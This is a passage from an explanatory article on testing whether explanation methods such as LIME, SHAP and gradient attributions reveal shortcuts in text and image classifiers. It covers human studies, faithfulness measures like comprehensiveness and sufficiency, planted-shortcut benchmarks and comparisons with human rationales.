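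The task was also easier than a real inspection because the workers only had to choose between two classifiers, one of which was always badly flawed. A developer usually has a single classifier and has to decide whether anything is wrong with it. The forced choice also can't show how often people would reject a good classifier.

### Deleting the unsuitable words

In a second experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers to repair the worse newsgroup classifier. Each worker saw ten posts with ten highlighted words each and marked the words that the classifier shouldn't use. The researchers then deleted those words from the training data and trained a new classifier. This went on for three rounds:

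1. Ten workers marked words, which gave ten new classifiers.
2. Five workers looked at each of the ten, which gave 50 classifiers.
3. Five workers looked at each of the 50, which gave 250.

The workers relied only on the meaning of the words. They didn't know the researchers would measure success on web pages from outside the newsgroups.

Accuracy on those pages started at 57.3% and rose over the three rounds. The researchers published the gain as a chart without printed values. In Singh's slide deck, *Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Predictions*, the chart's scale ends at 80%, so the average gain was less than 23 points. The researchers' own cleaning by hand had raised accuracy by 11.7 points. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so all three took just under 11 minutes.

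Each chain of three workers removed about 200 words with the varied selection of posts and 157 with random posts. Accuracy on the outside data improved less with random posts. At least half the workers chose to remove 174 of the 200 words, and all of them chose to remove 68. The classifiers' accuracies moved closer together from round to round, because later workers made up for poor choices in the first round. Ribeiro and colleagues took this as a sign that the workers were converging on similar, correct classifiers.

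But the workers may not have been very selective. Ten posts with ten words each make at most 100 different words per round, or 300 over three rounds. In a chain that removed 200 words, workers had therefore deleted at least two-thirds of the words they were shown. People who delete that freely will agree on many words without much thought, and they will catch most of the bad ones. The approach worked on this data, perhaps because the posts still had plenty of useful words, but its success is limited evidence that the workers could tell a shortcut from a merely weak clue.

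A third experiment used photographs instead of text. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten photographs with the classifier's labels to 27 people trained in machine learning. Two of the ten labels were wrong, one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without snow. From these photographs and labels alone, 12 of the 27 named snow as something the classifier might be using. After they saw the same photographs with the influential regions marked, 25 did. This experiment also had no comparison group, so a second look at the pictures may explain part of the increase.

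### Product reviews and scientific abstracts

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni ran a similar comparison in 2019, with much less encouraging results. They trained one good convolutional network and one weaker one on each of two collections of texts. The first contained Amazon product reviews, labelled positive or negative. The second contained abstracts from arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers, and each abstract was labelled computer science, mathematics or physics.

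The two weak networks had different flaws. On the reviews, the good network went through the training data eight times and reached a macro-F1 of 0.90, while the weak one went through it once and reached 0.81. On the abstracts, the weak network learned each class from a single subtopic, such as quantum physics for the physics class. It scored 0.85 on the full range of abstracts, compared with 0.94 for the good network.

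Participants saw one text at a time, and both networks had always given that text the same label. They saw each network's three most important words or phrases highlighted and chose the more reasonable network. A correct choice scored 1 if the participant was confident and 0.5 if not. A wrong choice scored −1 if confident and −0.5 if not, and "no preference" scored 0, so guessing averages zero.

The comparison covered nine explanation methods, two of which highlighted words or phrases at random. It used 100 texts from each collection, half of them labelled correctly. Across this task and two others, 367 crowd workers judged the reviews, with three workers per question. For the abstracts, which require some subject knowledge, the judges were 121 graduates and postgraduate students, with one person per question.

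| Method | Reviews | Abstracts | Abstracts, both networks right | Abstracts, both networks wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 | −0.11 | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| Random phrases | 0.02 | −0.12 | −0.16 | −0.07 |
| LIME | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Relevance propagation, words | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Relevance propagation, phrases | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| DeepLIFT, words | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
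| DeepLIFT, phrases | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.22 | −0.10 |
| Grad-CAM-Text (gradient-based) | 0.07 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Decision trees that imitate the network | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.22 | −0.03 |

On the reviews, no method did significantly better than random highlighting. The three workers who answered the same question hardly agreed with each other, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.05 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). On the abstracts, the best method scored 0.12 overall and 0.24 when both networks were right, but no method worked when both were wrong.

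Some choices had little to do with the quality of the highlighted words. When two explanations made about equal sense, people preferred the one with more highlighted fragments. This probably hurt the decision trees, because the tree for the better network tended to pick out fewer fragments. Some participants also said they marked a network down for fragments that ran awkwardly across the end of a sentence.

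In the second task, participants saw only three fragments from a text that the good network had labelled with more than 90% confidence, and guessed the label. LIME did best, scoring 0.69 on the reviews and 0.70 on the abstracts. It still scored 0.64 on both when the network's label was wrong, so its fragments usually led people to the same wrong label. LIME made labels look more convincing than the other methods did, but it barely helped people find the weaker network.

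The third task used texts that the network had classified with less than 70% confidence. Participants saw its label, its probabilities and three fragments for and against the label, but not the text, and guessed the true class. They mostly agreed with the network, with average scores between 0.28 and 0.60 when it was right and between −0.25 and −0.55 when it was wrong.

In one of the exceptions, the network labelled a computer science abstract as physics and gave "derive policy gradients" as a reason. The participant recognised the phrase and confidently chose computer science, even though the network had given that class a probability of only 0.07.

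### Why the results differ

The most likely reason is that the flaws were different. "Posting" and "Host" obviously have nothing to do with Christianity or atheism. A network that has gone through its training data only once makes more mistakes, but nothing in particular should make it rely on absurd words, so its highlights probably look only somewhat worse than the good network's. The abstracts fall in between. A network whose only physics training examples came from quantum physics should highlight words that are relevant but too narrow, and people with the right background could sometimes tell.

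The weak review network could also be identified without an inspection, because its F1 was lower. The flawed newsgroup classifier, however, had the higher held-out score. Highlighted words are meant to expose flaws that don't show up in the usual scores, and they did best on the classifier with such a flaw.

But the experiments differ in other ways too. The newsgroup workers saw six posts before they decided, and the later participants saw one text per question. If a person judges each text correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, and goes with the majority (tossing a coin for a tie), then the probability of the right choice after six texts is

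$$P = \sum_{k=4}^{6}\binom{6}{k}p^k(1-p)^{6-k} + \frac{1}{2}\binom{6}{3}p^3(1-p)^3$$

A $P$ of 0.89 requires a $p$ of about 0.74. The scores from 2019 can be put on the same scale by counting "no preference" as half right. A score of $s$ then corresponds to a success rate of $(1+s)/2$ if every answer was confident and $(1+2s)/2$ if every answer was unsure.

| Experiment | Reported result | Approximate success rate per text |
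|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 89% after six texts | 74% |
| Abstracts, best method, both networks right | 0.24 | 62–74% |
| Abstracts, best method overall | 0.12 | 56–62% |
| Reviews, best method | 0.07 | 54–57% |

These figures are rough, because one person's judgements of six posts are not independent and the varied selection was designed to bring out the most telling words. Still, the number of texts could account for much of the gap between the newsgroup posts and the abstracts, though not for the results on the reviews. At 54–57% per text, someone would reach only 57–63% with six texts, even with the best of the nine methods, which was not clearly better than random highlighting.

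No one has directly tested the absurd-words account. A direct test would vary only the kind of flaw, keeping the people, the number of texts and the explanation method the same.

Ribeiro and colleagues also simulated a user who already knew which features to distrust. They added ten artificial features to product reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature was twice as common in one class as in the other, but in the test data it was equally common in both. They then trained pairs of classifiers with nearly equal validation accuracy but test accuracy that differed by at least 5%. The simulated user marked every artificial feature in the explanations as untrustworthy and chose the classifier that relied on such features less. LIME with the varied selection worked best, but a real user would first have to work out which features were artificial.

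### Shortcuts that nobody has warned the user about

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when users don't know what to look for in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used only images (X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs). In the training images of a single class, they planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, which a model could use as a shortcut to identify that class. They counted a model as flawed if adding the shortcut to images from other classes switched their label to the planted class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

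They first compared heat maps, the image equivalent of highlighted words. When a flawed model labelled an image that had the tag, the heat map mostly pointed to the tag. On the hand X-rays, its similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method, on a scale where unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. The methods did much worse with the blurred background.

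The heat maps also made a sound model look flawed, which could easily lead a user who trusted them to reject it. A sound model ignores the tag, so its heat map shouldn't mark it. On the dog photographs, however, the sound model's maps had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.81 to the ideal map for a flawed model, while the flawed model's own maps scored 0.71 to 0.88. With the simplest gradient method, the sound model looked slightly more dependent on the tag than the flawed one did (0.76 against 0.71).

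A user may also see only images without the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues compared the heat maps of flawed and sound models on such images and concluded that the maps don't reveal the problem. For three of the four methods, however, the similarity between the maps was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak by their own standard, so the maps did change. But a user normally has only one model, with no sound version to compare it with, and a changed map doesn't point to a tag that isn't in the image.

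*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports the same limit for a network that had learned to rely on a patch added to its training images. When the network misclassified an image without the patch, a heat map of that image couldn't show the patch, and finding it required examining the training images.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some had heard about possible shortcuts beforehand. The study included SmoothGrad, a heat-map method; TCAV, which scores how much a model depends on named concepts such as stripes; and influence functions, which show the training images that mattered most for a label. The table gives the median ratings.

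| Explanation | Sound model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Flawed model, not warned | Flawed model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had a warning and used TCAV gave the flawed model a median rating below the midpoint. A warning without an explanation didn't help. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods work for people who don't know about the shortcut. This is a little harsh, since people without a warning who used SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the flawed model a median rating one point lower than the sound one, though still not below the midpoint.

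The newsgroup workers did well without any warning about headers, though they could compare the bad classifier with a better one. Words are also easier to interpret than patches of colour, since a bright area on a photograph of a dog could mark the fur, the background or something else. The 2022 results may therefore underestimate how well people can spot flawed text classifiers. But the problem of a missing shortcut also applies to text, as the absent footer showed.

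### A reply: the information is there, but people miss it

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected to how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. They showed that heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the test for known shortcuts, almost as high as the 1.000 for perfect heat maps, which makes the measure difficult to interpret.

Their alternative replaces the user with a second classifier, which predicts from an explanation whether the model behind it relies on a shortcut. The score is this classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 means the explanations contain no usable information. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound models. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30. The data were again images, in this case simple computer-generated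 shapes, and no people took part.

On one of the two image collections, the second classifier was right at least 98.7% of the time with heat maps. It was almost as accurate on images that lacked the shortcut and were outside the affected class, although a person would see nothing unusual in those maps. On the other collection, its accuracy with heat maps was between 72% and 83%. Cardozo and colleagues concluded that explanations often contain a lot of information about shortcuts in a form that people can't see.

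This is a fair criticism of the similarity scores, but it doesn't apply to the experiment with 200 people. It also isn't clear that the shortcut was still unknown in practice, because the second classifier had learned from 70 flawed models that all had the same planted shortcut. A developer who has such a collection already knows about the shortcut. The result would be more useful if a classifier trained on some shortcuts could recognise others.

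### Predicting what a detector will do

Another way to test whether people understand a classifier is to ask them to predict its labels. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) did this in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* with three programs that try to tell ChatGPT's answers from human ones. The 36 participants were students with a background in computer science, and 27 had never used an explanation method.

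Participants in the study first looked at a set of texts with the detector's labels, then predicted its labels for a second set. They then reviewed the first set with explanations added and predicted the labels for the second set again. Each participant saw explanations from one of three methods: LIME, SHAP or Anchor. Anchor gives if-then rules such as "if the text contains this word, the detector will usually label it machine".

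| Method | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after | p-value | "I understand why the detector decided this" (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | 0.006 | 3.60 |
| Anchor | 69.4% | 69.9% | 1.000 | 2.57 |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | 0.551 | 3.06 |

The small gains with SHAP and Anchor could easily be due to chance. People did almost ten points worse with LIME, yet they rated it the most useful of the three methods on all three questions.

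The design came from Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), which recommends testing people on different texts from the ones explained, because an explanation can reveal the answer for its own text. This may have happened in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's second task, where people guessed a label from the fragments that explained it. LIME did best in that task but worst in this study, so an explanation can make one label easy to guess without teaching people much about how the classifier labels other texts.

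Schoenegger and colleagues didn't include a group that made both rounds of predictions without explanations, so practice may have affected all of the "after" figures, but this doesn't undermine the comparison between methods. They suspect that the length of the explanations contributed to the difference between methods, because LIME showed ten words and SHAP scored every word in the text. LIME's explanations may also have been inaccurate for these detectors, since they did no better than random scores on one of the study's other tests.

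The task itself probably contributed too. Most people have a good idea of which words make a film review positive, but few know which words are typical of machine-written text. Without that knowledge, no highlighted word looks absurd, and readers can't tell a shortcut from a real difference between human and machine writing, a difficulty the newsgroup workers didn't have.

The detectors are now dated. Two are versions of RoBERTa, and the machine-written texts came from the ChatGPT of early 2023. A newer detector might rely on other features, but there is no obvious reason why people would find those more intuitive.

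### Letting software take the first look

If people mainly recognise what they already expect or what looks absurd, software can do part of the searching for them. Ravuru and Srivastava's 2026 method screens candidate features. For each one, it collects the training texts that contain the feature but have a different correct label from the one the feature suggests. It then checks whether the classifier gives these texts the suggested label more often than it does when the feature is absent.

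This automates the subgroup comparison that distinguishes the footer classifier from the content classifier. Nobody has to judge whether a footer looks suspicious, but a person or a program still has to list it as a candidate.

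## Are the highlighted words the ones the classifier used?

In most of those experiments, people judged whether the highlighted words were good reasons for a label and assumed that the classifier had used them. If it hadn't, we can learn little about the classifier from their judgements.

An inaccurate explanation can hide a shortcut or suggest one the classifier doesn't use. If an explanation of the footer classifier highlighted words from the body of a message, readers would think it used good evidence and approve it, even though it fails without the footer. If an explanation of the content classifier highlighted the footer, readers would reject a sound classifier, or a developer would strip footers from the training data for no benefit. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) similarly warn in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that a developer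 who relies on an inaccurate explanation of a mistake may miss its source and fix the wrong thing.

Faithfulness is how closely the highlighted words match the ones the label depended on. Plausibility is how much the highlighted words look to people like good reasons for the label. People can judge plausibility by reading the words, but to judge faithfulness they have to run the classifier on altered texts or use a classifier whose reasons they already know.

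### Deleting the highlighted words, or everything else

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven text datasets for testing explanations, set out two measures that researchers still use widely. Let $x$ be the text, $r$ the highlighted words, $x \setminus r$ the text without them, and $m(\cdot)_j$ the probability that the classifier gives to its original label $j$. Then

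$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in confidence when the highlighted words are gone, so a large value is good. Sufficiency is the fall when only the highlighted words remain, so a small value is good. Here are both measures for the spam message with "refund" and "urgent", using the filter for which either word is enough and the filter that needs both:

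| Highlighted words | Comprehensiveness, either word is enough | Sufficiency, either word is enough | Comprehensiveness, both words needed | Sufficiency, both words needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "refund" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "refund" and "urgent" | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| The whole message | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |

If either word is enough for the filter, highlighting only "refund" passes the sufficiency test but fails the comprehensiveness test. If the filter needs both words, the results are reversed. You therefore need both tests to detect the missing word in both cases.

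*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) gives a real example of redundant evidence. A Wikipedia comment contained two insults, but a person asked to mark the personal attacks marked only one. The classifier was as confident with that insult alone as with the full comment, yet deleting it lowered the confidence by only 0.001 because the other insult was still there. A shortcut could go unnoticed in the same way. If a header word and a sensible word are each enough for a label, an explanation that highlights only the sensible word has perfect sufficiency, and only its low comprehensiveness shows that something is missing.

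Neither measure penalises extra words, as the last row of the table shows. The filter ignores every word except "refund" and "urgent", so adding "Tuesday" to the highlights would change neither score. An explanation could therefore highlight a shortcut the classifier doesn't use and still get perfect scores.

For this reason, a fair comparison between methods has to fix the number of highlighted words. DeYoung and colleagues either used the average number that people had marked in each dataset, or averaged the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. The choice can matter a lot. In a 20-word message, the top 5% is one word and the top 10% is two, and highlighting the second word raises comprehensiveness for the first spam filter from 0.05 to 0.80.

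### Normalised scores

The scores also depend on how confident the classifier is when it sees no words at all. Carton and colleagues' classifier of personal attacks labelled an empty text "no attack". For a harmless comment, an explanation that highlighted nothing therefore had nearly perfect sufficiency. To correct for this, they divide by the fall in confidence for an empty text:

$$D = \max\bigl(0,\; m(x)_j - m(\varnothing)_j\bigr)$$

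$$\text{normalised comprehensiveness} = \frac{\max(0, \text{comprehensiveness})}{D} \qquad \text{normalised sufficiency} = 1 - \frac{\max(0, \text{sufficiency})}{D}$$

They also limit both scores to the range from 0 to 1. Higher is now better for both, whereas lower was originally better for sufficiency. In the first spam filter, $D$ is 0.80, so highlighting "refund" alone gets 0.06 for comprehensiveness and 0.94 for sufficiency, and highlighting both words gets 1 for each. If the classifier is at least as confident about an empty text as about the real one, $D$ is zero and the scores are undefined. This would happen with the footer classifier on every text that lacks a footer.

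*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, a 2026 paper on human rights cases, uses these normalised forms. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) instead divides the fall in confidence by the original confidence, which would give "refund" a comprehensiveness of 0.056. Scores with the same name are therefore often not comparable between papers.

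These scores are more useful within a single study. DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME, simple gradients, attention weights and a random ranking on the same classifiers. On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME, 0.142 for gradients, 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random words. LIME scored highest on six of the seven datasets. On a fact-checking dataset, attention scored barely higher than random (0.037 against 0.034), and the two had the same sufficiency. But on five of the seven datasets, attention matched the words people had marked better than LIME did, so the more plausible method was often less faithful by these measures.

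### Classifiers whose reasons are already known

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on classifiers simple enough to inspect directly. They trained logistic regression and decision trees on book and DVD reviews so that no label depended on more than ten words, then counted how many of those words each method recovered in an explanation of up to ten words. LIME recovered over 90% on average for both kinds of classifier and both sets of reviews. The greedy search did much worse than LIME on decision trees, because deleting a single word often has no effect on a tree's output.

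Like the deletion measures, this result doesn't show whether LIME also highlighted words the classifier didn't use. If a label depended on six words and LIME showed those six and four others, it would still score 100%. The classifiers were also far simpler than the ones people most need explained.

A follow-up experiment included harder cases, such as a forest of 1,000 decision trees. Ribeiro and colleagues deleted a random quarter of the features from the reviews, recorded which labels changed, and checked whether the explanations could predict those changes. LIME predicted them better than the three alternatives for all four types of classifier.

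### Planting a shortcut

For neural networks, researchers can't read off the right answer, but they can arrange for one. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this in five steps:

1. Choose a kind of shortcut, such as a made-up word that always goes with one label.
2. Copy some of the training texts, insert the shortcut, give each copy the label that the shortcut dictates, and add the copies to the original data. (This made each dataset 20% larger.)
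3. Train one classifier on the mixed data and another of the same type on the original data.
4. Run both on new texts that all contain the shortcut. The first classifier should get nearly all of them right and the second should do no better than chance.
5. Explain the first classifier's labels and count how many of the planted words are at the top of the ranking.

Step 4 makes the test convincing. Classifiers trained on the mixed data got at least 99.7% of these texts right, while those trained on the original data got 50%. The other words didn't help predict the labels, so the classifiers trained on the mixed data must have used the planted ones.

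Bastings and colleagues tried three kinds of shortcut: a single word, a word that counts only if another specific word is also present, and a pair of words whose order decides the label. They planted each in short sentences from film reviews, full film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or not. The classifiers were BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one word at a time. The table gives the share of planted words that each method ranked at the top, averaged over the three datasets.

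| Method | BERT, single word | BERT, word in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single word | LSTM, word in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| LIME (3,000 altered texts) | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

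Gradient size found nearly all the planted words in BERT but did poorly on the LSTM. Gradient times input did the reverse. LIME was never the worst by a wide margin and was usually a reasonable choice for both models, but it missed about a quarter of the planted words in the two-word shortcuts.

A score near 0.5 on a two-word shortcut often means the method found one word and missed the other. On the toxic comments, a reader had to go through an average of 26 words in the LSTM's gradient ranking to find both parts of the word-in-context shortcut. A user who saw only the top ten would usually have missed one of them.

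Small technical choices also made a large difference. The integrated gradients row uses a mask marker as the baseline for BERT and zeros for the LSTM. For the single-word shortcut in full film reviews, the score on BERT was 0.99 with the mask marker, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with the marker that normally fills unused space. Averaging the gradient's values instead of taking its overall size lowered that method's score on BERT to about 0.4.

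These figures come from one training run per classifier, and the planted words completely determined the label, whereas a real classifier may rely on a shortcut only partly. The ranking of methods differed between the two classifiers, so it probably won't hold for other networks. A developer can repeat the procedure by planting a shortcut in their own data and checking which method finds it in their own type of classifier.

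### When the known answer comes from the data

*GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) tests explanations on 1,610 sentences about the plots of well-known books. Each sentence has a female, a male and a non-binary version, and the classifier has to identify the version. The versions differ only in gendered words such as "she" and "his", so an explanation should highlight those words. An explanation's score is the share of its total attribution that falls on them.

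Integrated gradients did best on the BERT classifiers. LIME and a gradient-based estimate of Shapley values also did well. In the harder version of the task, in which only the words about the sentence's subject changed, most methods put less than a quarter of the attribution on the right words. No method beat a simple baseline that scores each word by how strongly it correlates with the label in the data.

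That baseline never runs the classifier, so it can't faithfully explain what the classifier does. It scores best because the benchmark's answer key lists the words that predict the label, and BERT might use other words. BERT has gender stereotypes from its earlier training, so an explanation that highlights "kitchen" in a sentence about a woman cooking may accurately show that BERT relies on a stereotype. Consistent with this, Wilming and colleagues found that retraining the part of BERT that stores word meanings raised the scores. Planted words are the better test for finding shortcuts because the experimenters check that the classifier uses them.

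*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tests for the opposite error. It uses data in which no particular word or position in the text should help the classifier predict the label. If an explanation method still favours certain words or positions, that bias probably comes from the method, and a user could mistake it for a shortcut in the classifier.

### Texts unlike any in training

Deletion tests and LIME share a more basic problem. The classifier was never trained on texts with words removed like this, so its confidence may fall because the text is strange rather than because an important word is gone.

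In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) showed that this can decide which method looks best. They compared leave-one-out with a method that replaces each word with alternatives suggested by BERT and averages the results. They scored both by removing the top-ranked words one by one and tracking the classifier's confidence, so a lower score is better.

| How the test removes words | Leave-one-out | Replacement by BERT |
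|---|---|---|
| Deletes them | 0.424 | 0.473 |
| Replaces them with BERT's suggestions | 0.507 | 0.492 |

These scores are for film-review sentences. Each test favoured the method that removes words the same way the test does. Pham and colleagues argue that comprehensiveness and sufficiency share this bias in principle. LIME's lead in DeYoung and colleagues' comparison may therefore be partly because it deletes words, as those two measures do.

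Even with more natural replacements, a word's score may not show whether the classifier used it. In the phrase "a good stepping stone", BERT gives "stepping" a 98% probability of being the missing word, so it mostly puts the same word back. The word's score is then close to zero however the classifier uses it. Pham and colleagues scrambled the classifier's weights three times, and the scores of such words stayed near zero each time.

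Another solution is to delete the top-ranked words from the training texts as well, train a new classifier and measure how much accuracy it loses. Deleting the top 10% of words lowered accuracy from 92.7% to 74.6% with leave-one-out and to 76.2% with the replacement method, a small but statistically significant advantage for leave-one-out. The differences at 20% and 30% were not significant. Retraining makes texts with missing words familiar to the classifier, but it also produces a different classifier from the one under inspection. If someone deleted "refund" from every training message, the new filter would learn to use "urgent", whether or not the old one did.

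How much this matters varies. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tests a small recent model. Replacing words with a mask marker instead of deleting them lowered Kernel SHAP's comprehensiveness from 0.658 to 0.584 on one task, but LIME, Kernel SHAP and a related method still beat leave-one-out and random scores. It makes sense for methods that delete several words together to do better, given how leave-one-out handles "refund" and "urgent".

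### Unstable explanations

LIME chooses its altered texts at random, so two runs on the same text can highlight different words. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) ran LIME 100 times on each of several newsgroup posts. For one post, the top three words were "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" every time. For some other posts, the selected words changed between runs.

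LIME works better with more altered texts. In the planted-shortcut experiments with BERT on long film reviews, it found 44% of the ordered pairs' words with 100 altered texts, 70% with 1,000 and 71% with 3,000. Running LIME a few times is an easy way to check whether the number is large enough.

A stable explanation can still be wrong, though. Zhang and colleagues also made artificial data with eight features, in which different features mattered in different regions. LIME often picked the features that separated the regions and missed the ones that mattered within them, until the researchers made its neighbourhood ten times narrower. (Nor does stability make the words good reasons. Zhang and colleagues considered the three words in the first post relevant, but "sternlight" looks like a surname and "netcom" like an internet provider, much like the header words and posters' names in the religion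 newsgroups.)

### Conflicting explanations and conflicting measures

Different explanation methods can rank the same word very differently. In one of Bastings and colleagues' examples, a BERT classifier labels a film-review sentence that contains the name "Eastwood". The size of the gradient ranks the name highest, gradient times input and LIME rank it lowest, and integrated gradients ranks it in the middle. A developer who suspects that the classifier relies on actors' names could find evidence for or against that suspicion, depending on the method. Someone who wants to hide what a classifier relies on can also make its explanations look harmless.

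Measures of faithfulness don't always resolve such conflicts, because they conflict too. Shanklin and colleagues show this for comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure called infidelity. Infidelity tests whether the attribution scores predict what happens when the text changes. If the changes are deletions of sets of words $S$, and $\phi_i$ is the score of word $i$, it is

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_S\left[\Bigl(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i - \bigl[m(x)_j - m(x \setminus S)_j\bigr]\Bigr)^2\right]$$

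and lower is better. For any two of the three measures, there are cases in which they rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

Even one measure can reverse itself. In the spam filter for which either word is enough, leave-one-out gives each word 0.05 and Shapley values give each 0.40. Their infidelity depends on which deletions the test includes:

| Deletions in the test | Leave-one-out | Shapley values |
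|---|---|---|
| One word at a time | 0 | 0.12 |
| Both words together | 0.49 | 0 |
| All three deletions, equally often | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can't distinguish between these two explanations, since both highlight the same two words. Some checks also favour a particular method by design. Sarpong and Commey mention one that tests whether an explanation's scores add up to the change in the classifier's output. Shapley values pass this test automatically.

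Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general idea of faithfulness leaves several choices open, such as which altered texts to compare and how to combine the results, and that people should justify those choices by what the explanation is for. When the purpose is to find shortcuts, failing to highlight a word the classifier used is usually the most serious error, because nobody will investigate that word. This is a reason to weight comprehensiveness more than sufficiency, with the number of highlighted words fixed. An invented shortcut is less serious, since a developer can delete the suspicious word and see whether anything changes.

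### Where the methods stand now

Recent studies still use much the same methods and measures. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), for example, applies LIME and Kernel SHAP to large language models and computes comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the top 10% to 50% of words. It uses only 200 texts per dataset because of the amount of computation required.

In *EvalxNLP*, Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) use versions of the two measures that only partly disturb the words, because they consider complete deletion inaccurate. They compared eight methods on film reviews with XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT. DeepLIFT had the best faithfulness scores overall, SHAP agreed best with the words people had marked, and integrated gradients gave the simplest explanations.

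*Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models* (Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita, 2025) compared six methods and found that LIME came closest to human judgement and attention was the most stable. But none of the study's four measures tests how removing the highlighted words affects the label. Attention's stability therefore does not rebut DeYoung and colleagues' finding that attention sometimes did little better than random words.

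The conflict between faithfulness and plausibility also appears in newer kinds of explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) compared highlights of single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases. Pairs of phrases did best on most measures, but there was a trade-off between comprehensiveness and agreement with the words people had marked. If this trade-off holds more widely, developers who choose an explanation method because its highlights look sensible may get one that leaves out words the classifier used. Those words could easily include shortcuts, which people would not mark as reasons for the label.

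## What does it show when a classifier and people pick the same words?

Another common way to check an explanation is to compare it with a human rationale, the words a person marked as the reason for a label. A match doesn't reliably show that the classifier works for the right reasons, because developers can train an explanation to resemble people's marks. A mismatch may mean that the classifier learned a shortcut, but it has many other possible causes.

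### Collecting human rationales

People usually mark the words while they label the texts. Herrewijnen and colleagues found in their survey that marking words at most doubles the time for tasks like sentiment classification. Some researchers ask for all the words that indicate the label, but most ask only for enough to support it. One project told people not to "go out of their way to mark everything". In such a collection, unmarked words can still be good reasons for the label.

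*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known collection for hate speech. It has 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, another social network. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. If most of them chose hateful or offensive, two or three workers then marked the words that justified the label. Some of these workers hadn't labelled the post themselves, so some of the marks are one person's reasons for other people's decision. Workers marked about 5.5 words per post, and the average post has 23. They marked nothing in normal posts, which make up 41% of the posts with a majority label.

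### Scoring the overlap

Suppose people mark four words in a text and the explanation highlights five, three of which are also among the four. If $R$ is the set of marked words and $H$ the set of highlighted words, the usual scores are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|H \cap R|}{|H|} = \frac{3}{5} = 0.60 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|H \cap R|}{|R|} = \frac{3}{4} = 0.75$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|H \cap R|}{|H|+|R|} = \frac{6}{9} = 0.67 \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap R|}{|H \cup R|} = \frac{3}{6} = 0.50$$

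IoU (intersection over union) is the same as the Jaccard index. Papers usually call the first three scores token precision, token recall and token F1 because they count tokens (words or pieces of words).

These names are easy to confuse with the scores for labels. A token recall of 0.75 means the explanation included three of the four marked words. It doesn't measure the share of hateful posts the classifier finds. Many papers print token F1 and label F1 in the same table, but a classifier can score near 1 on either one and poorly on the other.

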